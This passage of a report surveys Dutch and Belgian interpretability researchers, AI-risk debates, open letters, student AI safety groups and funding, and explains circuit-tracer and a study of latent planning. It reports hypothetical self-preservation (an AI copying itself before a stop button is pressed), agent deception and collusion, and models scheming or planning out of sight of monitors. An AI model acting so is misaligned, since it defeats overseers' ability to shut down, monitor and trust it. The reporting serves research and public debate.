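The conflict of interest is real, but it is weak evidence that the worry is unjustified. Dismissing work because of its funder would also cast doubt on research that has little to do with campaigning. Van Heezik describes Open Philanthropy as a funder of American think tanks on existential risk, but it also helped pay for Michael Hanna's work on circuits, and few people would reject his results for that reason.

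### How the 2023 petition changed

In June 2023 dozens of former politicians, scientists and writers signed the Dutch petition "Politiek, neem controle over AI" ("Politicians, take control of AI"). Security Management names its initiators as Kees Verhoeven, a former member of parliament for the liberal party D66, and Mark Thiessen, a former campaign strategist for the conservative-liberal VVD. They wanted European rules before the end of the year, with the Netherlands taking a leading role. They also wanted every ministry to work out where AI would fundamentally influence its field. Their main argument was that policymakers would have done far more about market power, privacy violations, cyber threats and disinformation in the early years of the internet if they had known what they know now.

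Meindertsma, another of the initiators, had written a first version that put more emphasis on existential risk. He told van Heezik that fewer people would have signed that version. The group therefore shifted the emphasis to existing problems such as prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy. Meindertsma saw no conflict in this, because in his experience people who worry about extinction also care about the other dangers.

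Waag, one of InDeep's civil society partners, still refused to sign, as did the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom. Van Heezik attributes this to an allergy to existential risk among such organisations, but that is his interpretation, as he quotes neither of them on its reasons. Waag's refusal also isn't evidence of what InDeep's researchers think, since they can build demonstrations with Waag without agreeing with it about petitions.

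Because Meindertsma rewrote the petition, it is a poor measure of Dutch concern about extinction. Someone who signed because they were worried about disinformation may not have thought about extinction at all. But the demands made sense for either reason, and Meindertsma was quite open about the rewriting.

### Dobbe against the extinction story

Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is already happening. He told van Heezik that superintelligence is a convenient subject for technology companies because it lets them shift discussion from present problems to possible future ones and so avoid regulation. He attributed much of the interest to opportunism, saying that think tanks were receiving millions and students could win prizes and grants for working on the subject.

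He sets out a more technical case in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an essay about the summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak held at Bletchley Park that November. "Safety washing" is his term for making a show of concern about safety while leaving companies free to carry on.

Dobbe's argument comes from system safety, a field engineers developed for automation in aviation and nuclear power. In that field, safety is a property of the whole situation in which people use a machine. He says there is no such thing as a safe hammer, because its safety depends on who swings it and at what. Alignment researchers try to build safety into the model. He thinks this can't work, because the harm comes from how a model interacts with people, other technology and its surroundings. More reliable software isn't necessarily safer. A program that selects families for fraud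 investigations may apply its rules without error and still ruin innocent people if the rules are bad.

Dobbe is also sceptical of certification. He cites the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had peanuts retested for salmonella until the result was negative. Nine people died despite a certification system. Dobbe expects AI companies to treat tests for misinformation or hate speech in much the same way.

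This directly conflicts with the proposal Zuidema and his co-authors made a month earlier. They have a partial answer, because an independent body with access to a company's data would be harder to fool than a laboratory that takes orders from the chief executive. But the independent body would still certify a model before anyone knew everywhere people would use it, which Dobbe sees as the main problem.

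Dobbe is also interested in how models work. Engineers speak of the "curse of flexibility", the idea that software becomes dangerous once it is so complex that nobody understands what it should and shouldn't do. Dobbe thinks that large language models have this problem by design, and that companies make it worse when they don't let the people who build on their models look inside them. Interpretability could help with part of this. An engineer could use it to learn what a model does with a patient's records, for instance, but not whether the hospital should be using the model at all.

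Dobbe and other critics say there is no scientific evidence for extinction by AI. Meindertsma questioned how much that matters when the risk is so serious. He thinks a conceivable disaster is reason enough for research and precautions.

People can conceive of many disasters and can't prepare for all of them, so Meindertsma needs some reason to think that this one is likelier than most. He prefers the term "catastrophic risks", and his main fear was a more concrete scenario, in which people use AI to break into computer systems. An AI would only have to be better than a good hacker at finding security holes. Anyone could then write a virus that disabled most of the world's devices, and with them the supply of food and much else.

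Dobbe's complaint about science fiction is a weak objection to this scenario, because the scenario doesn't require superintelligence and the harm depends on what people do with a tool, which he says safety researchers should examine. The two men might well agree on some precautions, such as more secure software for hospitals and food suppliers.

They also reacted fairly similarly to the crisis at OpenAI that month, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. Meindertsma took it as proof that there was no conspiracy in the industry, only a struggle between people who wanted money and worried scientists. Dobbe has little regard for the approach to safety of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, but he thought Sutskever and some of the board had apparently resisted the rush to commercialise.

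The evidence from 2023 is mixed on whether talk of extinction distracts from regulation. Sunak's speech before the summit supports Dobbe's view that it does, because he quoted the warning about extinction and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The Dutch petition supports Meindertsma's view that it does not, because a man who feared catastrophe helped to start it and it called for rules within the year.

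### The academics who did warn

Scholars at the University of Amsterdam signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, according to filmstudies.nl's *UvA scholars sign open letter*, but it names only Amir Vudka, who studies film. He thought GPT-5 could be a game changer.

Two signatories in Eindhoven, Wim Nuijten and Daniel Kapitan, explained at length why they signed in *AI has the potential to save humanity*, an article in the university's news magazine, Cursor. Nuijten is the scientific director of the university's AI institute, and Kapitan is a fellow there. Like Zuidema, both started from the fact that nobody knows what happens inside a large language model. Zuidema took this as a reason to study the models and regulate their use, while Nuijten and Kapitan thought it was also a reason to stop for a while.

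Nuijten feared a general AI with plans of its own. It might shut down arms factories to stop war, or object to how people treat cows and pigs, and eventually conclude that the world would be better without people. Developers could include a stop button, as the draft European AI Act required, but a clever enough system might notice the button and copy itself elsewhere before anyone pressed it. He had once expected general AI in forty or fifty years but now thought it might take fewer than twenty. He wanted much more work on alignment, though he didn't expect anyone to solve it soon. He also hoped that people would reread the letter in thirty years and laugh at how foolish its signatories had been.

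Kapitan was more worried about companies. He works with a business that matches patients to clinical trials, and a language model had recently made part of his work redundant, but he called himself a technology optimist. He objected that humans were no longer sufficiently involved and that developers used trade secrets as an excuse to keep researchers out. He wanted to split up the big technology firms and have Europe spend 20 to 30 million euros on reproducing a system like GPT-4 in the open. He didn't believe the pause would happen, but was pleased that the letter had made people in the industry more aware of the problem.

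They disagreed most sharply about openness. Nuijten said that OpenAI should not publish the architecture of GPT-4, because a later version might be able to end life on earth. He compared publishing it to handing out nuclear weapons to many small groups. Kapitan wanted the architecture published for peer review. He admitted that dangerous knowledge can spread, but didn't trust the companies to keep it to themselves. This dispute affects interpretability researchers at universities, who can't apply most of their methods to a model without access to its internal states.

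Kapitan also considered the climate crisis a bigger problem than AI, arguing that AI is only code and infrastructure, which people can switch off. Nuijten's story about the stop button directly counters this argument, because if he is right, it may be too late by the time anyone wants to switch AI off.

Neither of them represents the interpretability groups. Nuijten told Cursor that language processing wasn't a focus in Eindhoven, where researchers were using neural networks for things like medical scans.

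A shorter appeal followed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Computable, a computer industry trade publication, lists four signatories from the region: Yves Moreau of KU Leuven, Aleksandra Pizurica of Ghent, Simon Friederich of Groningen and Cosimo Della Santina of Delft. None of them belongs to the research groups in InDeep or to the Belgian interpretability labs, although three of their universities have people working on interpretability. Signing didn't commit them to much. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would be an enormous risk, so someone who thought it that unlikely could sign in good conscience.

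Tim Bakker, who studies machine learning (Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative, 2023) as a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, has said publicly that he is immensely worried about increasingly capable AI, partly because researchers put far less effort into understanding what happens inside the models than into making them more powerful. According to Pakhuis de Zwijger's *Existential risks of artificial intelligence*, he also spoke at an evening with the Berkeley AI professor Stuart Russell at the Amsterdam debate centre.

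The local researcher on the stage agreed with the linguists about how little anyone understands, but drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. There was enough interest for a second evening, *AI existential risk and what to do about it*. Pakhuis de Zwijger announced Connor Leahy, who ran the London safety company Conjecture, followed by a panel of Dutch politicians, experts on ethics and policy, and an activist.

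### The open letters of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent appeals from Dutch academics have been about dangers other than extinction. In June 2025 *Open Letter* (Guest, van Rooij and colleagues, 2025) urged universities in the Netherlands to stop adopting AI uncritically. Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij are computational cognitive scientists at Radboud University, where InDeep also has two investigators. They and their colleagues called for a ban on AI in student assignments and asked universities to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. They compared the AI industry to the tobacco and petroleum industries, and wrote that its products stop students from learning to think for themselves. The letter collected 1,919 verified signatures. In July 2026 Guest reported that Radboud's executive board had still not replied.

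These critics object that AI doesn't do what its makers promise, whereas Nuijten and Meindertsma fear that it will one day do far more. Zuidema doesn't fit well in either group. He shares the critics' distrust of companies and their wish to keep commercial interests from steering science. But in 2023 he called reactions such as talk of plagiarism pointless, though he didn't say whom he meant, and the letter's reading list includes a blog post by Iris van Rooij titled "Against automated plagiarism".

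A second letter followed in December. In *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future*, Zaga, Guest, Dobbe and colleagues (2025) addressed the parties forming a new Dutch government. They objected to plans for large public investments in AI and listed many harms, including the childcare benefits scandal, in which automated decisions did terrible damage to families, and cases of psychosis and death linked to chatbots. They also wrote about data centres' use of energy and water, and the low pay of people who label data. They didn't mention extinction. They also claimed that AI models have no genuine understanding of people or the world, a kind of claim that interpretability researchers try to test.

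One InDeep investigator, Iris Hendrickx, who works on text mining at Radboud, is among this letter's 700 verified signatories. Zuidema, Fernández, Arianna Bisazza, Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Antske Fokkens are not on the list under their own names. This is weak evidence of their views, as some people signed anonymously and most Dutch academics signed nothing. Other signatories include Vlad Niculae of the University of Amsterdam, Lea Krause of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Stefan Frank of Radboud and Ward Gauderis, a doctoral researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

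The list of signatories also suggests that the debate is not simply split into two hostile camps. Marleen Stikker of Waag signed, and so did Kees Verhoeven, whose petition Waag had refused to support in 2023. Remmelt Ellen also signed. He is a coordinator of AI Safety Camp, the programme where the Antwerp project on bilinear layers began. The letter, which Dobbe had helped to write, was about present harms and the power of companies. It evidently could still attract people from AI safety, even though Dobbe had accused much of that field of looking in the wrong place.

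In January 2026 Marleen Huysman of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and other experts made a more modest request, for the next government to set up an independent AI Council (VU Amsterdam, *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council*, 2026). The council would advise on laws and investments. Its members would be experts from universities, education and civil society, and companies could contribute but would have no seats. More than fifty professors and other experts signed. The university lists seven signatories from its own staff. They include Frank van Harmelen and Stefan Schlobach, who both work on AI, but not Fokkens, InDeep's investigator there.

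Schlobach had also signed the December letter, although the proposals in the two texts differ somewhat. Zaga and colleagues wanted an end to unregulated experiments in public spaces and no special treatment for AI. Huysman's group suggested regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision. The priorities they gave the council were innovation, digital sovereignty and the effects of AI on courts, health care and education.

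Zuidema and his co-authors had proposed in *Nature* a body in which scientists would test generative AI and decide whether to certify it. More than two years later, Dutch experts were still asking for a much weaker body, a permanent council that could advise the government.

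## What connects the groups with student AI safety organisations?

A few interpretability researchers have helped run or teach in student organisations for AI safety. Leonard Bereska co-founded the Amsterdam group. Gabriele Sarti was on the Groningen group's team while he was a doctoral researcher in InDeep. Leon Eshuijs, a doctoral candidate under InDeep's Antske Fokkens, supervises interpretability research by master's students in the Amsterdam group. The Belgian universities appear to have no comparable student groups.

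### The Dutch groups

The Delft AI Safety Initiative began around the end of 2022. Jan Wehner, a master's student in computer science, ran it with four other students. In an interview the following spring for Delta's *Humans of TU Delft*, he estimated that 20 to 30 people were actively involved. The group had already held two hackathons, one on how to test whether an AI system is safe enough to release. One of Wehner's main worries was that a system's reward might not capture what its designers want, the problem Bereska illustrated with a robot arm. He thought such a mistake could be catastrophic in a much more powerful system.

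The Delft AI Safety Initiative's main activity was an introductory course. According to its September 2024 application form, participants read for two hours a week and then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to seven, led by someone who had already taken the course. The fourth week was about testing models and supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. The fifth week covered both interpretability and governance, which gave participants enough time to learn why safety researchers care about interpretability but hardly enough to learn how to do it.

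Bereska and several other doctoral candidates founded the Amsterdam group in September 2023. Stoop (2024) reports in *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary* that it grew from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral candidates in its first year. Bereska said he had expected researchers to join but was surprised by how many students did, and that the students were the most worried. He also asked lecturers in person whether their courses had room for AI safety, and found them more open to it than he had expected.

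Bereska co-taught a section on the safety of language models in a master's course on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. He lists the section's three topics in *academic*: training with human feedback, mechanistic interpretability, and how structure develops inside a network during training. Tim Bakker, the doctoral student who had spoken publicly about his fear of advanced AI, prepared the material on the third.

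Students have since taken over much of the organising. AI Safety Amsterdam's *About us* names a director, Andreea Ioana Chivu, and two co-directors, Julia Belloni and Ana Paula Castillo. Their adviser, Patrik Bartak, used to help coordinate the Delft group. AI Safety Amsterdam says it aims to reduce the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. It offers a technical course and a governance course with a curriculum from BlueDot, an organisation that develops AI safety courses. The technical course covers alignment, interpretability and ways to reduce risk, and ends with a project, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Local AI Initiatives*.

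The Groningen group may be about as old as the one in Delft. Populer's *AI Safety Initiative Groningen* gives 2022 as the group's founding year, but the page is a copy of a company profile and so not very reliable. Tilburg, where Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała work, also has a group, the Tilburg AI Safety Initiative, but it concentrates on governance.

Around the start of 2024, representatives of the Dutch groups and some campaign organisations began to meet. *Dutch AI safety coordination forum*, a post about the meetings, counts 162 completions of the introductory course and 74 people at hackathons. Many groups depended on volunteers, few academics offered or supported projects, and people who finished the course had little to move on to. The representatives wanted a strategy for approaching established academics, but after the second meeting they realised nobody had time to work on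 it. The Netherlands had plenty of people who could have supervised a project on the internal workings of language models, many of them in InDeep.

### The panel with Ajeya Cotra

The Amsterdam group started with two large events on existential risk. On 27 September 2023, three OpenAI researchers answered questions, mostly from the audience. ELLIS unit Amsterdam's *Engage with OpenAI Experts* (2023) advertised the evening by claiming that humanity's survival was at stake.

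The following month the group held a panel called "AI Risks: From Today to Doomsday". The main speaker was Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical research on catastrophic risks from AI. She is known for a long report in which she forecast when AI might transform the economy, using biological brains as a guide to how much computing power this would take. She spoke and took questions for 45 minutes, and an hour-long panel discussion followed. ELLIS sponsored the event.

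Bakker was on the panel with three more senior academics. Eric Nalisnick of the University of Amsterdam worked on probabilistic models and ways to build human knowledge into AI systems, and had been a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Iris Groen, at the same university, compared computational models with recordings of the human brain to study how people see. Jakub Tomczak of Eindhoven University of Technology worked on generative models, which produce new data such as images.

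The slides from the Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative list six questions. The organisers first asked which dangers worried the panellists most, and suggested misuse, concentrated power, social bias, "automated capitalism" and AI takeovers. They then asked the panellists to explain alignment, how they dealt with the fact that their own research could do both good and harm, and which problems have no technical solution. The last two questions were how humanity would fare once machines surpassed people in overall capability, and when AI might transform the world.

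The discussion was broader than its title suggests, since someone worried about racist hiring software could have answered the opening question without mentioning extinction. The final questions assumed much more, and a sceptic could answer "never" only by rejecting the premise. The slides contain no answers, so they are not evidence of what Nalisnick, Groen or Tomczak thinks about catastrophic risk.

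None of the speakers belonged to a language-interpretability group. The closest was Nalisnick, who wrote a 2025 paper with Khurana and Fokkens on whether hate-speech detection software follows the definition used in its training data. ILLC lists the paper among InDeep's publications. Bakker's teaching shows he also knew about interpretability, but his field was machine learning.

This may mean little, since the organisers may have just invited people they knew. Nobody has said whether they asked a linguist, though they could have found one nearby. The university's Computational Linguistics Seminar meets in Lab42, a building that also appears in photographs on the safety group's website. Charlotte Pouw, a doctoral candidate in InDeep, helps organise the seminar.

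ELLIS's Amsterdam unit invites any local AI initiative at the university that needs support to get in touch, so its support for the group isn't a sign that the city's machine-learning researchers share the group's view of the danger. The other initiatives it lists include a seminar on causality, a mentoring scheme and a series of talks on search engines. An earlier version of the page, from the University of Amsterdam, mentioned the group's events on existential risk. The current version describes courses, hackathons and research, and doesn't use the term.

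### Eshuijs and the master's students

The Amsterdam group has a small team of master's students who research mechanistic interpretability. Bereska used to supervise the team, and one page of the group's website still lists him. The home page and AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub* now list Eshuijs, who is the only supervisor listed on the *Research Hub*.

Eshuijs studied AI at the University of Amsterdam but is doing his doctorate in the Computational Linguistics and Text Mining Lab at the Vrije Universiteit. His supervisors are Fokkens and Shihan Wang. Fokkens is one of InDeep's principal investigators, but Eshuijs's project belongs to a different programme, the Hybrid Intelligence Center.

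Eshuijs writes on his website that he wants to align AI models with human values, and that he sees mechanistic interpretability as a way to make language models safe and detect undesirable behaviour. This safety motive is unusual among people so close to InDeep, though he doesn't mention extinction or any other catastrophe. We can't assume that Fokkens shares this motive, since supervisors and their students often have different reasons for doing the same research.

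His published work could come from either tradition. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) examines classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. If nearly every training review that mentions a certain actor is favourable, a classifier may learn to rely on the name and misjudge a negative review of the actor's latest film. The researchers used actors' names because they could control this shortcut and knew its effect. Earlier studies had mostly identified the words that influence such a prediction, while Eshuijs and his supervisors examined how the model processes the shortcut internally. A linguist can learn from this how a model handles evidence in a text, and a safety researcher can practise detecting when a model gives a good answer for a bad reason.

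The students haven't published much through the group, which lists only their interpretability project, still in progress. Bereska has supervised more projects, but most were part of his university job, so they don't all count as the group's work. He lists 19 students up to 2024. Eight worked on interpretability or closely related questions, such as how language models represent truth or what a network trained on the board game Othello has learned. Another examined whether language models discriminate when they select job applicants. Nine worked on medical data, mostly about pancreatic tumours.

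### Sarti and the Groningen group

The clearest direct link between InDeep and a student group is in Groningen. AI Safety Initiative Groningen's *Important Information* lists Sarti under "Research and Upskilling", where he introduces himself as a doctoral student with a passion for languages who works on interpretability. At the time he was in the university's Computational Linguistics Group. He names Arianna Bisazza, Malvina Nissim and Chrupała as his supervisors in his university profile, *G. (Gabriele) Sarti, MSc*.

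For the academic year 2024–2025, AI Safety Initiative Groningen announced three discussion groups, on mechanistic interpretability, governance and privacy, and what neuroscience could contribute to alignment. Each would meet for about two hours every fortnight, guided by an expert or an experienced student. The initiative's *Research & Discussion Groups* states that they have no affiliation with the university. Sarti therefore joined in a personal capacity, and his membership doesn't make the student group a partner of InDeep or his department.

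Members of the Groningen student group have also researched steering. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) cites a 2025 manuscript by Steven Abreu, Joris Postmus, Alexander Müller and Jeremias Ferrao, who are all on the group's team page, and four others. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) is earlier work from the same circle.

Instead of adding a vector to the model's internal state, as in ordinary steering, researchers multiply the state by a matrix called a conceptor. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 to control recurrent networks, the kind of network the Amsterdam linguists were studying soon afterwards. To make one, researchers record the model's states h on examples of the behaviour they want and average the products of the numbers in each state, which gives a matrix R:

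R = average(h hᵀ)

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and α controls how much of the state the conceptor lets through. If the examples have strength r along one of R's independent directions, the conceptor keeps this fraction of the state in that direction:

r / (r + α⁻²)

With α = 1, a direction of strength 9 keeps 90% of its value and one of strength 0.1 keeps about 9%. The model's state therefore stays close to the patterns in the examples, whereas adding a vector pushes every state the same way.

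None of the four is known to belong to InDeep. Abreu was a doctoral student working on brain-inspired hardware, and Müller was a bachelor's student in AI. Ferrao wrote on the team page that he studied interpretability and alignment because careless use of artificial general intelligence could lead to catastrophe.

Sarti has since become a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University in Boston. In *Gabriele Sarti*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, he explains why he cares about AI existential safety. He writes that safety work has become urgent because companies are rapidly deploying agents, AI systems that use many tools to plan and carry out long tasks. Research has also shown that a model's written reasoning often differs from how it reaches a decision. He worries that deception or collusion between agents might appear only in long tasks, where current methods would have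 trouble finding it.

He wants to combine feature attribution with counterfactual tests. Suppose an agent pays a fraudulent invoice after reading forty documents. Attribution could suggest which document mattered, and the researcher could then remove that document and see whether the agent still pays. This is similar to his work on translation, where he traced a wrong pronoun back to the words that caused it.

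This is a safety framing, though Sarti doesn't mention extinction even where it would fit the question. He was active in an AI safety group as a doctoral student, but his thesis was about translators, so one can infer little about his interest in safety from it. There is no mention in his profile of the group changing his mind.

### Belgium

There is no public sign of a student AI safety group at Leuven, Ghent or Antwerp. The Leuven AI Forum is the nearest equivalent, but it is a non-profit for AI policy and ethics, with no stated focus on catastrophic risk. In 2024 Gergő Gáspár wrote in *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* that he knew of no AI safety groups at the universities in Brussels either. He co-directed ENAIS, a European network for people who organise such groups, and wanted to start a city-wide group that could help students start their own. ENAIS looked for someone to run the Brussels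 group in *Executive Director for AIS Brussels*, but had not secured the money. The plan was mainly about policy.

Belgian researchers can still get into AI safety without a local group. Thomas Dooms, who began his doctorate under José Oramas in November 2023, spent the summer of 2024 in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. According to his website, tdooms, he worked in Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey's interpretability stream and wrote a conference paper and two workshop papers there. At the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, doctoral researcher Tibo Vanleke studies AI safety, alignment and interpretability under Vincent Ginis and two other professors, focusing on transparent decisions in social and economic systems.

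### Does philanthropic money steer students towards existential risk?

Roel Dobbe's complaint that prizes and grants tempt students to work on extinction risk is partly about groups like these. Van Heezik, who interviewed him, drew on a *Washington Post* report about elite American universities. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had set aside almost half a billion to recruit talent for the field, and some students could get fellowships of $80,000 a year. The Dutch student groups look much more modest, although Wehner mentioned prize money at the Delft hackathons.

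Supporters of student groups openly want to influence careers. *AI safety university groups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the groups as a way to get more people to work on reducing existential risk. It adds that a reading group can attract dozens of participants and make them more likely to work on AI safety. So Dobbe is right that this is recruitment, but recruitment can work without concealing anything, and engineering firms and investment banks also recruit on campus.

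The Groningen group received a grant from Open Philanthropy and has published a long account of its concerns about the foundation, including its ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor, had invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation for most of its history, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. The foundation had also given money to OpenAI and received a seat on its board. The students thought these ties were most likely innocent, but they encouraged readers to look into them and send objections.

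The students also quote the terms of the Open Philanthropy grant, which allowed them to spend the money on reading groups, career workshops, research and events, and required only a report of at least two paragraphs at the end. They conclude that the grant doesn't compromise their independence.

The students are probably right that nobody tells them what to discuss, but this doesn't fully answer the criticism. They write that catastrophic risks are one of their priorities and that Open Philanthropy is inclined to support them for this reason. A donor can greatly influence a field without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which groups can afford a course and a speaker. Students who hope for another grant also have a reason to keep the priorities that won the first one. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offers funding for new projects of this general kind through its *Capacity-building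 grants for AI risk*.

Public money can influence what researchers study too, as Sarti's years on machine translation for InDeep show. But NWO funds research on many subjects, while a student who wants to start an AI club may find that the most willing donor cares mostly about catastrophic AI risk.

Groningen's programme is fairly broad for a group with such a donor. AI Safety Initiative Groningen says it covers the full range of existing and potential harms. Six of the 16 people on its team page study law, and one of them is mainly concerned about mass surveillance. Amsterdam's group has a narrower mission, but the complaint about philanthropy is harder to apply to it because the only supporter Bereska named in his 2023 talk was ELLIS. Open Philanthropy's only disclosed link to the Cotra event was that it employed the speaker.

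Bereska and Wehner both say they became worried as they learned more about AI, and neither mentions money. But as organisers, they are the people least likely to have needed persuading. None of the groups appears to have published figures comparing what members planned to do before joining with what they did afterwards, which would be better evidence than the terms of a grant.

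## Who has moved to industry laboratories, and did their research questions change?

Michael Hanna of the ILLC spent March to September 2025 at Anthropic as a research fellow, partway through his doctorate. He helped build circuit-tracer, a tool for tracing how a language model arrives at its next word, and studied whether models plan ahead without writing their plans down. Safety is more prominent in this work than in his earlier papers, but most of its research questions predate the fellowship.

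A six-month fellowship isn't a change of career, and researchers from the region also move between universities.

| Researcher | Group | Thesis subject | Destination | When | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Hanna | ILLC, Amsterdam | How language models process language | Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | January–February 2023 | Research resident (temporary) |
| Michael Hanna | ILLC, Amsterdam | As above | Anthropic, a frontier laboratory | March–September 2025 | Research fellow in interpretability (temporary) |
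| Thomas Dooms | University of Antwerp | Interpretability, including bilinear layers | MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers | Summer 2024 | Participant (temporary) |
| Jaap Jumelet | ILLC, Amsterdam | Grammatical structure in language models | University of Groningen | After his 2024 thesis | Postdoctoral researcher |
| Gabriele Sarti | University of Groningen | Interpretability for machine translation | Northeastern University, Boston | After his defence in December 2025 | Postdoctoral researcher |

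None of these moves led to a permanent job in industry, whether on a safety team or elsewhere. But other people who trained in the same groups may well have taken permanent jobs at technology companies, so these four careers can't show how often researchers leave.

Hanna apparently hasn't finished his doctorate, so it is too early to say where he will work afterwards. ELLIS, the European network that co-organises his doctorate, lists the doctorate's end date as 31 August 2026, but Hanna wrote in his 2025 CV that he expected to finish around March 2027. The journal that published his latest article still described him as a doctoral student in June 2026, and ILLC lists him as a doctoral candidate. There is no public sign of a later job at Anthropic or anywhere else.

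### How circuit-tracer works

Hanna's earlier circuits consisted mostly of whole attention heads and MLPs, each of which can do several jobs at once. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for building circuits out of features, which ideally stand for one concept each. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's products, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Outsiders couldn't repeat the study because they had no access to the model's internals, and there was no public code for the method.

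Hanna and another fellow, Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote such code for models that anyone can download. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who had led the work on the original method, mentored them. Anthropic released the tool on 29 May 2025. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the company linked the release to Dario Amodei's argument that people's understanding of AI lags far behind its abilities.

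The tool first swaps the hard-to-read parts of the model for more readable copies, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues explain in *circuit-tracer* (2025). The hard-to-read parts are the MLPs. For each MLP, researchers train a transcoder, a second network that receives the same input h and tries to predict the MLP's output y:

z = f(Ah + b)

ŷ = Bz + c

These formulas work like those of the sparse autoencoders Hanna had used to study ambiguous sentences. In both, z is a long list of features, f removes negative values, and A, B, b and c are learned in training. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity it receives, whereas a transcoder uses that activity to predict the MLP's output, which lets the transcoder replace the MLP in a circuit.

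The prediction is never perfect, so the program calculates the error, y − ŷ, and adds it back. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original for the sentence under study. But the error terms differ for every sentence and nobody can interpret them, so if a lot of the signal passes through them, the explanation has large gaps.

The program next freezes two things at the values they have for this sentence: the attention pattern, meaning how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the factors the model uses to rescale its vectors. Once these are fixed, a signal travelling from one feature to a later one only goes through multiplications and additions by known numbers. The program can then calculate exactly how much a source feature s contributes to a target feature t:

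contribution = zₛ × (uₜ · Mdₛ)

zₛ is how active the source is, dₛ is the vector it adds to the model's state, M is the frozen route from the source to the target, and uₜ is the pattern the target responds to. If the source's activity is 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the source adds 1.5 to the target's input.

The program repeats this calculation for the important features and for the most likely next words. The result is the attribution graph, a network of arrows that run from the words of the prompt through the features to the possible next words. The full graph is far too dense to read, so the program keeps only the most influential nodes and arrows. A researcher then looks up the texts that activate each remaining feature most strongly, labels the feature and groups similar ones.

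The last step is to test the labels by changing the features' activity. Hanna and his co-authors asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer "Austin" because the two cities often appear together, but the graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. They multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and added features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, at ten times their usual strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

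This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital. But multiplying a feature by ten takes the model well outside its normal range, so the test is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they contribute in ordinary use.

In another test, the researchers gave the model the Spanish for "Michael Jordan plays" and suppressed the features for Spanish. The model's continuation changed from "baloncesto en la NBA" to the English "basket for the Boston Celtics". Jordan never played for Boston, but the sport was still basketball, which suggests that the model represents sport and language separately.

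Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, because the program freezes the attention pattern. For some tasks, that is the most interesting part. Each graph also covers only one sentence, and nobody knows how best to combine many graphs into an account of a whole task. In his research proposal, Hanna adds that researchers check feature circuits with improvised tests because there is no standard one. He had used faithfulness to measure circuits of heads and MLPs, but it suits feature circuits poorly, since a small, readable circuit may influence the model's output and still be unable to do the task alone.

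The tool works with models of up to 14 billion weights, while earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. People who can't program can use it on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Users have made almost 5,000 graphs, according to Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*. Curt Tigges, science lead at the organisation that connected the tool to the website, had led a 2024 study with Hanna on how circuits develop during training.

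The tool is also connected to the linguistic tradition. Hanna and his co-authors presented it at BlackboxNLP, the workshop Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała helped start, and the paper's first example is a sentence about the keys on the cabinet.

### Do language models plan ahead?

Hanna's second project at Anthropic was a study with Ameisen, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which was accepted at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked whether a model that writes one word at a time ever prepares for a word it hasn't reached yet. They call this latent planning, to distinguish it from plans a model writes out.

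They give a safety reason for asking. Researchers have provoked models into scheming (working towards a secret goal) and caught them by reading their written reasoning. A model that could plan without writing anything down might escape this monitoring. The answer therefore affects whether people can oversee advanced AI by reading what it writes, as Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie hopes.

Earlier researchers had mostly looked for planning by training probes to predict a model's future words from its internal states. Hanna and Ameisen think this isn't enough. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict the numbers to come, but counting in twos doesn't take any planning. They require a representation of the later word that has two effects:

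- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word later on.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" before it writes "is". If removing this representation stops it from writing "Austin", the model is planning forward. It would be planning backward only if the representation also caused the "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

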